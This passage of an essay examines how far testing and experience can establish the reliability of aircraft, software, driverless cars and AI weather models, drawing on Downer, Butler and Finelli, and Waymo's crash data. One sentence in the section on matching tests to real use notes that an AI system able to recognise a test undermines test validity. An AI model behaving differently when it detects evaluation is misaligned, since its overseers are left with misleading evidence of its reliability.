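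Engineers can try to estimate how often parts will fail together. But to check the estimate, they would need to observe very rare joint failures, and doing so again takes longer than any test can run.

### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On 28 April 1988, an 18-foot section of fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 flying at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands. The rush of air swept a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, out of the plane. Another 65 people were injured, but the pilots managed to land.

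In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) uses the accident to show how careful tests can mislead. Boeing's engineers knew that a fuselage might crack, so they designed the skin to fail safely. Metal straps divided it into panels ten inches square. A crack that reached a strap was supposed to turn, opening a small flap that let the air out gradually. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long, a limit based on the worst damage the engineers expected a broken engine blade to cause. To test this, they drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, and the skin opened as planned.

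They also tested for metal fatigue, the gradual cracking that repeated loads cause. A fuselage expands slightly each time it fills with pressurised air, so engineers measured its fatigue life mainly in flights. They pressurised a half-section of fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights in its design life, and found no major cracks. The Aloha aircraft had made only about 90,000 flights.

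| What the engineers assumed | What happened to the Aloha aircraft |
|---|---|
| Fatigue depends mainly on the number of flights | It was also 19 years old and flew in warm, salty air |
| Glue holds the overlapping metal sheets together | The glue failed in places, and salt water got in and corroded the metal |
| An engine blade would cause the longest tear | Tiny cracks at neighbouring rivet holes joined into one crack longer than 40 inches |
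| Cracks grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them | The small cracks linked up suddenly |

To reproduce these conditions, Boeing would have had to age many fuselages for decades, in different climates and with different manufacturing faults. Downer calls the failure an epistemic accident, one that happens because engineers held a reasonable belief that was wrong. He considers such accidents unavoidable, and more likely in novel designs.

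"Unavoidable" is too strong a word for this accident. American accident investigators blamed the airline's maintenance. Boeing had already warned airlines about the weak glue, and in 1987 the regulator had ordered inspections of some of the joints. One passenger noticed a crack in the fuselage while boarding but told nobody. Downer accepts that others may explain the accident differently, and says he uses it to illustrate his argument rather than prove it. His narrower point holds, because the fuselage passed both tests and neither included the conditions that destroyed the aircraft.

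### Learning from crashes and keeping the design

Airliners are nonetheless extremely safe. In 1929 there were 51 fatal commercial accidents, about one for every million miles flown (Downer 2017, *Book Review*). According to a 1998 calculation, someone would have to take a flight every day for 19,000 years to have an even chance of dying in a crash (cited in Downer 2017, *The Aviation Paradox*).

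Downer gives much of the credit to learning from failure. Two de Havilland Comets broke up in flight in early 1954. Investigators could not find the cause of the first accident because the wreckage was under the sea, and airlines soon resumed flying the aircraft. After the second, engineers traced the break-ups to fatigue around openings in the fuselage, where square corners concentrated stress. Later airliners had rounded windows. After Aloha, engineers also changed how they managed fatigue and paid more attention to how cracks grow.

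Lessons as specific as these help only if the next aircraft resembles the last one. Manufacturers have therefore kept to much the same basic design for about 70 years, and they relied on composite materials and electronic flight controls only after military aircraft had used them for decades. In Downer's account, regulators check how similar aircraft have performed, satisfy themselves that the changes won't make things worse, and expect the new aircraft to do about as well. However, the official calculations give the impression that regulators worked out its reliability from tests and models.

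The argument that experience fills the gaps left by rules is awkward for people who require inspectable steps, because they can read every calculation in an aircraft's approval file and still not learn why the aircraft is safe. People who judge by performance can accept it more easily, since a service record is one measure of reliability. But that record is evidence only for designs similar to those it covers.

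Nuclear reactors show the limits of relying on experience. Only about 400 were operating in 2011, and they were of many different designs. After Fukushima, experts elsewhere said the disaster revealed little about their own plants because the reactors differed so much. Downer replies that, by the same logic, accident-free years at other plants aren't evidence that theirs are safe.

He also cites Concorde, which departed from the usual design and had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, a far worse rate than that of ordinary airliners. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with only one crash, the true rate could plausibly be anything from one in 9,000 flights to one in two million.

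### The judgement behind the tests

Even a simple-looking test depends on disputed judgements. Before an aircraft engine goes into service, engineers run it at high speed and fire dead birds into it from a cannon. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) describes an argument over how fast the birds should travel. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), chose 200 knots, though aircraft may fly at up to 250 knots at the heights where they meet most birds. The FAA said the slower speed was the harder test, because the fan blades would take a heavier slice of bird at the worst angle. A pilots' association doubted that anyone had proved this. The most damaging speed also varies with the design of the blades.

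FAA staff often don't know a new system well enough to settle such questions, so the agency authorises some of the manufacturers' engineers to act for it. By 1992 it had about 11 of these deputies for each member of its own certification staff, up from three in 1980. Downer concludes that the FAA assesses the people who build aircraft more than the aircraft themselves.

Safety then depends on judgement that outsiders can hardly audit. Regulators can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a minor modification, but they can't define exactly where one becomes the other. Boeing presented the 737 MAX as a new version of a long-proven aircraft. Two crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people, after new software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Downer attributes the crashes to avoidable design failings at a company whose engineering culture had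 declined. But the crashes also expose a weakness in his account. People can misjudge how similar two designs are, and he offers no dependable way to detect bad judgement before an accident.

Rules and checks still prevent ordinary mistakes. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 because workers had not refitted four bolts. Downer considers this the sort of error that a manufacturer's procedures should easily catch.

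### Calculations that deserve trust

Vincenti and another historian of technology, Edward Constant, thought that doubts like Downer's mattered little to engineers, who need to make things work and generally succeed. Downer agrees about most technology. He says a society that builds bridges would be in trouble if it doubted calculations of the strength of steel.

His argument explains fairly well why those calculations are different. An engineer can pull a steel bar until it breaks, repeat the test on other bars, and then make the bridge several times stronger than necessary, so a moderate error does no harm. But reliability is an absence of failures, which nobody can measure directly in advance. When the target is one failure in a billion hours, a small gap in the model can ruin the estimate.

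The Boeing 787's battery shows how large the error can be. Boeing estimated that the battery would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. In January 2013, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, two batteries overheated within ten days.

Downer's argument is much stronger for physical machines than for software proofs. The optimiser in CompCert, the verified compiler, is dependable because of a proof, not because of decades of crashes and small corrections. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that even mathematicians come to trust a proof through a social process, but a computer checked most of the optimiser's proof. Written steps can therefore be enough when the whole claim is about symbols.

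Downer also risks giving analysis too little credit for the safety of airliners. Investigators needed a theory of how metal cracks to understand the Aloha accident, and without one they might have blamed the pilots or replaced the wrong part. He does say that engineers first calculated and measured everything they realistically could, then used experience to deal with the remaining uncertainty. On that reading, analysis and experience depend on each other.

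### A technology that changes every few months

Downer's reasoning implies that nobody should claim ultra-high reliability for a technology whose design keeps changing. A developer may replace a language model several times a year, and outsiders can't easily tell how much the new version has in common with the old one. That makes the old version's record weak evidence about the new one.

Experience with software can accumulate quickly. If ten million people use a program for an hour a week, it runs for 520 million hours in a year. But engineers learn little from those hours unless someone notices the failures and finds their causes. After the Aloha Airlines accident, investigators could identify a type of joint and tell airlines to inspect it. Engineers can seldom trace a neural network's mistake to a single part, and what they learn may not apply to the next version.

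The aviation industry's practices suggest keeping one version fixed wherever failure would be serious, and trying new versions first where mistakes would do little harm. Developers would also have to investigate near misses and publish what they found. Downer wants governments to plan for reactor meltdowns, instead of relying on calculations that meltdowns are too unlikely to matter, and to reconsider building several reactors on one site. The equivalent for software is to limit the harm a program can do when it fails, and to avoid having every hospital depend on the same program.

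The drawback of this advice is that an unchanged version keeps its known faults, while a replacement might make fewer mistakes. Airlines gave up a long record of experience when they replaced piston engines with jets, which eventually proved more reliable. However, the first jet airliner in passenger service, the Comet, had fatal crashes caused by metal fatigue in its fuselage.

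## How much reliability testing can establish

If developers keep a version of a system unchanged, they can count how often it works. Fairly simple mathematics then shows that a few thousand tests can support a failure rate of one in a thousand, but almost no amount of testing can support one in a billion.

### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails on each input with probability p, and one result has no effect on the next. It handles a single input correctly with probability 1 − p, and n inputs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

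1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A program that fails on average once in 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 inputs without a failure. A tester who saw no failures in 1,000 inputs and concluded that the program fails less often than once in 1,000 could easily be wrong.

To find out what a clean run does rule out, the tester looks for a failure rate so high that a clean run would be unlikely. The usual choice is a 5% chance:

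(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If a program reads 1,000 test scans without a mistake, the tester can be 95% confident that it makes mistakes on no more than about 3 scans in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in 20 such 1,000-scan tests would end without a mistake. A single mistake in the 1,000 scans raises the limit to about 4.7 in 1,000.

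Engineers need 3,000 demands without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a safety function fails less than once in 1,000 demands, or 4,600 for 99% confidence (Ladkin and Littlewood, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, 2015). Testing on this scale is practical for a program that shuts down a reactor in an emergency, because engineers can simulate thousands of emergencies.

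### One failure in a billion flights

Flight controls run all the time and have a far stricter target. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA calculated how long testers would have to wait, on average, to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails.

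| Units on test | Average wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They noted that testers could rarely afford more than ten units. A single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. By the rule of three, 95% confidence that the system met its target would require the units to run without failure for a combined time of three times the target mean time to failure.

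Testers can save time if a system rarely has to act. If the system handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the average wait would be 1.3 years. But a flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second, and testers must also check whether each answer is right.

Cheaper computing has partly changed this since 1993. Running ten million simulated copies would cut the average wait to about six weeks, but the result would then depend on how well the simulator represents very rare events.

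### Extrapolating from the bugs already fixed

Programmers fix bugs as they find them, so a program usually becomes more reliable during testing. Some engineers hoped to measure this improvement and extrapolate from it instead of waiting for the last rare failures. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs.

One program, A1, failed on 98% of inputs after programmers fixed one bug, 11% after the second fix and 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these rates, which assumes that each fix removes about three-quarters of the remaining failures.

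At ten inputs a second, the flight target is fewer than 2.8 failures per million billion inputs. On the fitted line, A1 would reach it after 23 fixes, but each remaining bug is rarer than the last and takes longer to appear. The 23rd would cause a failure about once in 107 trillion inputs, so testers would need about 340,000 years to find it. For the other five programs, the equivalent time ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

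Even this calculation is optimistic. Each of A1's last three fixes removed only about a third of the remaining failures, so the line was already too optimistic by the sixth fix. The calculation also assumes that no repair creates a new bug.

### Separately written versions

Identical copies of a program share every bug, as the Ariane 5 failure showed. To avoid this, some engineers proposed having separate teams write different programs for the same task and using the majority answer. With three versions, the system gives a wrong answer only if at least two fail on the same input.

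If the versions fail independently, each with probability p, the chance of that is about 3p². Suppose each fails once in a million runs and the system runs once a second. The chance of a system failure in an hour is then

3 × (0.000001)² × 3,600 ≈ 0.00000001, or 1 in 100 million

Without independence, Butler and Finelli point out, the figure could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

As with aircraft backups, no test is long enough to confirm that the versions are independent. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would probably see no joint failure. If they assumed independence, they would estimate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

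An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson also gave direct evidence against the assumption that versions fail independently. They obtained 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. Each version failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000 on average, but the versions failed together much more often than independent programs would have. Some researchers disputed the experiment, but others got the same result. A likely reason is that programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult. Using several versions may still make a system safer, but multiplying their failure rates does not show by how much.

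### Predicting the next period from the last

The rule of three gives an upper limit, but an engineer may want to know how likely a system is to keep working. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini answered this in 1993 in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* using Bayesian reasoning, in which a person starts with a degree of belief in each possible failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives.

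If the engineer starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, then after T hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

T / (T + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 91% chance of surviving the next 100 hours and a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000. However long the system has run without failure, its chance of running that long again is 50%. For the estimated risk of failure on a ten-hour flight to fall to one in a billion, the system has to run for about ten billion hours without failure, the same figure as in Butler and Finelli's calculation.

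Engineers usually know something before the test begins. In the simplest version of the calculation, experience with similar systems might count for as much as B hours of failure-free running, and the formula becomes

(B + T) / (B + T + t)

Suppose an engineer believes a system has even odds of running for a million hours without failure, and a failure-free test of 1,000 hours raises that period to 1,001,000 hours. Nearly all the confidence then comes from what the engineer believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that evidence about good development methods could justify such a strong prior belief.

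Evidence that a program has no faults is more useful, and Ladkin and Littlewood mention later work that combines such evidence with a record of use. Suppose a proof makes an engineer 90% sure that a program is correct. If the program then runs for T hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another T hours without failing is at least 97%, however often it would fail if it did have a fault. That is much higher than 50%, but reaching the flight target would still take about 45,000 years of testing. The same method can't be used for a large neural network, because nobody has grounds for being 90% sure that one never makes a mistake.

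### How far a driverless car must drive

Road safety has a less demanding target than aviation. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, examines how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as existing traffic. Crashes in the United States then killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least that safe. At the time, no developer had logged much more than a million miles.

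Estimating the actual death rate to within 20% takes much longer, because it requires about 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety specialists in December 2025, asked why anyone would assume only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years.

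This is a fair correction, but a fleet of that size is already in public use. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test-driving them *before* release. Much of the evidence since then has come from cars carrying passengers, so the public has shared the risk of collecting it.

### Waymo's record on injuries

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, has the most useful record because it publishes its mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its cars' crashes on city streets, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

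| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Human drivers would have had about 1,020 crashes with injuries over that distance, and Waymo had about 180. That gap is too large to be due to luck. The result has also been fairly steady. In 2025, the newsletter Understanding AI reported that Waymo had 34 crashes that set off an airbag in its first 96 million miles, compared with 159 expected of human drivers. The newsletter also reviewed Waymo's 45 most serious recent crashes, and the one that was most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off.

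The comparison depends on some choices. Many people never report minor crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo's cars also often drive with nobody inside to injure. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026) reports that nearly half of the 121 million miles they drove in California over 18 months were without a passenger. Waymo answers that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which they opened fell by as much.

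A more basic limit is that the human figures cover all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. The comparison shows that Waymo's cars are safer than the traffic they join, but not how they compare with a careful, sober driver.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, supports the main result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) describes how researchers reviewed reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving cars and judged which ones an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. In Austin they had 4% more, but the sample was small. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies, which have to report crashes but not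 mileage.

### Too few miles to judge deaths

The distance a fleet needs depends on how common the harm is. Using Waymo's figures for human injuries and RAND's for deaths, the rule of three gives:

| Harm | Distance without one, for 95% confidence of beating human drivers |
|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 0.8 million miles |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 14 million miles |
| Death | 275 million miles |

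Waymo's record in Atlanta is stronger evidence about injury crashes in general than about the most serious ones. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles there and had about 7 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 56 over the same distance. Waymo also lists 100% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, because it had none. But human drivers would have had only about two, and they would have had none about 15% of the time by chance.

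The whole fleet is in a similar position for deaths. At RAND's rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in the fleet's 271.3 million miles. Waymo does not report deaths separately, and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Waymo said in an earlier update that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, so it must have passed RAND's 275 million in about July 2026.

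That threshold applies only to a fleet with no deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a news article, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Counting even one death in 271.3 million miles raises the 95% upper limit to about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, above the human rate. A statistician who excludes the death because the Waymo did not cause it should also exclude similar deaths from the human figures. With so few deaths, decisions like this can determine the result. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a comparable case in Dallas in August 2026.

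Waymo has other evidence that its cars prevent deaths. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and replaced each driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is reasonable evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but it can't reveal a new kind of fatal mistake that only a computer would make. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need about 42 years to reach 8.8 billion miles.

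### Counting miles across software versions

These totals combine every version of the software that Waymo has used without a driver. Waymo says that splitting the miles between versions would leave too few for each. But under the rule of three, the count restarts at zero when the program changes. At 4 million miles a week, reaching 275 million miles without a death would then take about 16 months. Anyone who counts the older miles is relying on prior evidence, as in Littlewood and Strigini's formula, and must judge how similar the versions are.

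Even when the cars in a fleet are alike, a fix applied to all of them may not work. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because they could pass stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Khaleej Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated the whole fleet. American regulators began examining the repair in November 2026. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has had no citations since March.

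### The same limit for written rules

These calculations apply both to programs made of written rules and to those made of trained weights. Butler and Finelli were writing about software in which programmers had written every instruction. Testing can show that either kind of program fails less than once in 1,000 or 10,000 uses, and data from a large fleet can show how often it causes common harms, but testing can't establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

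Testing can't prove that neural networks are ultra-reliable, but it can't prove this of flight software either, so anyone who raises this objection to neural networks should raise it to flight software too. But engineers can add other evidence for flight software, including proofs about its code and, as Downer argues, long service records of similar designs. For an opaque system whose design keeps changing, test results may be nearly all the evidence there is.

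Butler and Finelli thought this left engineers with an unappealing choice between accepting a much less demanding reliability target and no longer claiming that experiments support the strict one.

### Tests that match real use

Every figure so far assumes that inputs follow the same pattern in testing as in use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two patterns have to be identical, and that testers have to notice every failure. They describe a typical customer who wants to use an operating system in critical equipment and has records of about 100 million hours without a failure. That is more than enough hours, but they are weak evidence of reliability in the new equipment unless it will send the operating system the same mixture of inputs.

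One rare input can invalidate a reliability estimate. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a technician enters a special combination of inputs to put it into maintenance mode. Records of normal use usually leave this mode out. If new equipment occasionally produces that combination by accident, the software will fail at a rate that no one could have predicted from the records. An AI system that can recognise a test also undermines the assumption that tests represent actual use.

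Testers may also not know which conditions matter. Ladkin and Littlewood describe developers who assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals, and who had tried to make sure of it. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where the company has driven too little for a useful result. Hatlestad reports that in May 2026 Waymo took its cars off freeways across the country because they had repeatedly driven into closed construction zones. Three more cars then drove into a closure on US Highway 101, and in November California banned Waymo from every freeway in the state. The company's good record on city streets had not revealed the problem.

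## Whether measured performance carries over to new conditions

People who want explainable methods expect surprises like Waymo's trouble on freeways, because they believe that only someone who knows why a method works can tell where it will fail. Their favourite example is a medical program from the 1990s. Weather forecasting is a better test of the claim, because forecasters now run physics-based models alongside models trained on past weather and can compare them day by day.

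### Asthma and the pneumonia model

In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several kinds of program on hospital records to estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But one researcher had used the same records to produce a list of readable rules, and one rule was that patients with asthma were *less* likely to die than others.

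Doctors on the project knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. In the records, however, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than those without it, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. A hospital that used the risk scores to choose whom to send home would have denied some patients with asthma the care that had kept their scores low.

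Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, told this story in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper with five colleagues. The team had decided not to use the network on patients. They could have corrected it for asthma, but it might have learned other misleading patterns that the rules had not revealed.

For the 2015 paper, Caruana and his colleagues built a readable model from the records of about 14,000 patients. It adds up a separate score for each fact about a patient:

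total = score for age + score for asthma + score for blood pressure + …

The program learns from the data a score for each fact about a patient, and a few scores for pairs of facts. A standard formula turns the total into a probability of death. A doctor can look at a graph of how the score changes with, say, age. On records that the researchers had set aside, this model was slightly more accurate than a random forest. Asthma again lowered the total, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. A doctor who spots a misleading score can correct it by hand.

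A test on similar records would not have exposed the problem. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of asthma patients die when given intensive care and 20% would die at home. The model predicts 5%, and 5% of the asthma patients in the test records did die. Records from another hundred hospitals would only make the tester more confident, as long as those hospitals also put asthma patients in intensive care. The prediction becomes wrong when a hospital acts on it and sends these patients home.

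The case supports readable models, but discovering the problem also required knowing about the intensive care. A reader with no medical knowledge might have taken the rule for a new fact about asthma. A trial in which hospitals used the scores to choose treatment could also have exposed the problem, though patients might have died in it. Doctors can also be satisfied with a wrong explanation, as they were with the reasoning behind the drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats.

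### Two ways to forecast the weather

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs what many meteorologists consider the best physics-based weather model. The model divides the atmosphere into boxes about 9 km across and stores the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity of each. Equations for the motion of air and the flow of heat give each value's rate of change. The computer uses these rates to work out the values a few minutes later, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the day being forecast.

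A learned model contains no such equations. Its developers train a neural network on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past global weather, usually from 1979 onwards. The network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state six hours later. To forecast ten days ahead, the computer runs the network 40 times, using each prediction as the next input. Learned models are 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast as the best physics-based ones, according to Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*

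Learned weather models still depend partly on physics models. ECMWF produces ERA5 by combining observations with its physics model, so a network trained on ERA5 learns partly from that model. Most learned models also start each forecast from an estimate of current conditions that a physics model helped to produce.

ECMWF began running its own learned model, the AIFS, operationally in February 2025, alongside its physics model. It announced that the AIFS beat physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, and used about a thousandth of the energy. The AIFS did this on a coarser grid, with points about 30 km apart. But such scores are mostly averages over ordinary weather, and people most need warnings of unusual weather.

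### Heat beyond the local record

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on weather more extreme than anything in their training data for the same place and month. They took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest winds from 1979 to 2017 for each small square of land in each calendar month. They then collected every case in 2020 that broke one of these records: 162,751 of heat, 32,991 of cold and 53,345 of wind. Neighbouring squares often broke records in the same heatwave, so there were far fewer separate events than cases.

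Across all weather in 2020, most of the learned models beat HRES, ECMWF's most detailed single physics-based forecast. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was better at almost every lead time. The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated their severity. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts had a soft upper limit near the old record. Zhang and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the models cannot extrapolate.

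Other researchers soon disputed that reading. A network trained to minimise its squared error learns to forecast the average of the outcomes that are possible given its input. Suppose the record is 40.5°C and the evidence shows that tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38°C or 42°C. The best forecast by this measure is 40°C. It will be 2 degrees too cool whenever the record is broken, even though no forecaster could have done better with the same evidence. HRES instead calculates one possible future, which can be as extreme as the real weather.

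An ensemble avoids the problem because it consists of dozens of forecasts, each for a different possible future, from which forecasters can estimate the probability of a record. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one for 2022. Of the heat records that year, 39 to 45% were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made. For WeatherNext 2, a learned ensemble from Google, the figure was 9 to 17%.

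An ensemble could achieve this by forecasting extreme heat all the time, so Wessel and colleagues also used the Brier score, which counts false alarms. It is the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the record fell and 0 if it did not. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score for records was 24% better than that of the physics-based ensemble. It also did better when the researchers checked the forecasts against thermometers at 5,778 weather stations, although by this test it missed about half of the records entirely.

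*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) examined forecasts of heat well past the old records. Two days ahead, four learned ensembles scored 18 to 34% better than the physics-based one at the record itself, and 55 to 62% better for heat far beyond it. This is not a decisive answer to Zhang and colleagues, because only 28 cases in the whole year were that hot, and most of the improvement came from days without such heat, on which the physics-based ensemble had raised too many false alarms. In the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2 was about 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble. For wind, some of the learned ensembles lost their advantage at longer lead times, and one was worse throughout.

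Zhang later worked with some of the critics. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, gave four models the same task for 2022 and counted two kinds of mistake. These are the results for heat records:

| Model | Records it missed | Forecast records that did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% |
| GraphCast (learned) | 70% | 50% |
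| Aurora (learned) | 73% | 29% |
| Pangu-Weather (learned) | 82% | 50% |

Of the four models, HRES is best for someone who only wants to avoid missing a record, and Aurora is best for someone who mainly wants to avoid false alarms. The usual scores give opposite rankings because they weigh these two errors differently. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts* relied heavily on a score that ignores false alarms, though Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and also reported tests that count them. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) first applied the same statistical correction to each model's forecasts. After the correction, the learned models' forecasts often carried more information about extremes than those of HRES.

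The ranking also depends on what counts as the true temperature. ECMWF has two standard estimates of past conditions. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues found about 623,000 heat records in one and 796,000 in the other, but only 317,000 in both. When Van Velthoven and colleagues went back to single forecasts for 2020, the learned models had smaller errors on heat records than HRES when measured against one estimate, but larger errors when measured against the other.

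A learned model can forecast local record heat at least as well as a physics model, provided it gives probabilities. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that whether it can extrapolate is still open. A record temperature for London may be ordinary for a summer day in Madrid, and the data used to train a global model include many such days.

### Storms removed from the training data

Sun and colleagues designed an experiment to get round this difficulty. They trained FourCastNet, an early learned model that needs fairly little compute to train, on data without strong tropical cyclones. They deleted every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which is roughly the level of a Category 3 storm (lower pressure means a stronger storm). This removed a quarter of the data. For comparison, they trained other versions on all the data, on data with a random quarter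 missing but every strong storm kept, and on data without the strong storms of one ocean basin. They trained each version five times from different random starting weights, making 25 networks.

They then tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the highest level. The versions that had trained on strong storms forecast these storms fairly well but made them a little too weak. The version trained without strong storms failed. When Hurricane Lee approached its peak in 2023, its winds had risen by 85 miles per hour in a day, but every forecast from this version showed the storm weakening at first and never getting much beyond Category 3. Nothing in the forecasts indicated that they were unreliable.

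Ordinary test scores would not have revealed the problem. The version trained without strong storms failed only at predicting the strength of the strongest cyclones. It was about as accurate as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones and even on the paths of the strongest ones.

The networks could transfer what they had learned from one ocean to another. Versions trained on strong storms in the Atlantic, but none in the western Pacific, forecast that all the Pacific storms would intensify. For 3 of the 13 Pacific storms, they did about as well as the version trained on everything. But deep low-pressure storms from outside the tropics, which were in all the training sets, did not help. Those storms can have the same central pressure as tropical cyclones but behave quite differently, because they draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw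 theirs from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses.

In April 2024, Dubai had about twice as much rain as the highest amount in the training data for the region, yet GraphCast and the AIFS forecast it up to eight days ahead. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) attributes this to similar storms in the training data for other parts of the world.

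Sun and colleagues tested only one learned model, but they expect others to have the same weakness because all of them learn in the same way. Newer models have improved on real storms. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the model behind WeatherNext 2 located about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025 more accurately than the physics-based ensemble did, but still underestimated the strongest winds. A storm can also be unusual in its path. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather beat physics models on cyclone tracks overall from 2020 to 2024, but did poorly on the few storms that turned suddenly.

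### Sullivan and Scorzato on the missing evidence

Philosophers disagree about what is needed besides a good test score before relying on a model in new conditions. Emily Sullivan argued in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the obstacle to learning about the world with a neural network is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, which she calls link uncertainty, rather than the network's opacity.

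Sullivan compares equally opaque networks. One classifies marks on the skin as cancerous or harmless from photographs. Dermatologists already have plenty of evidence that cancerous moles look different, so they have good reason to think the network is detecting a real difference. Another network guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs on a dating site. Its developers suggested that it had detected effects of hormone exposure before birth, but it could as easily have relied on hairstyles or camera angles. Researchers would learn more about the hormone explanation by studying faces and hormones than by reading the network's weights.

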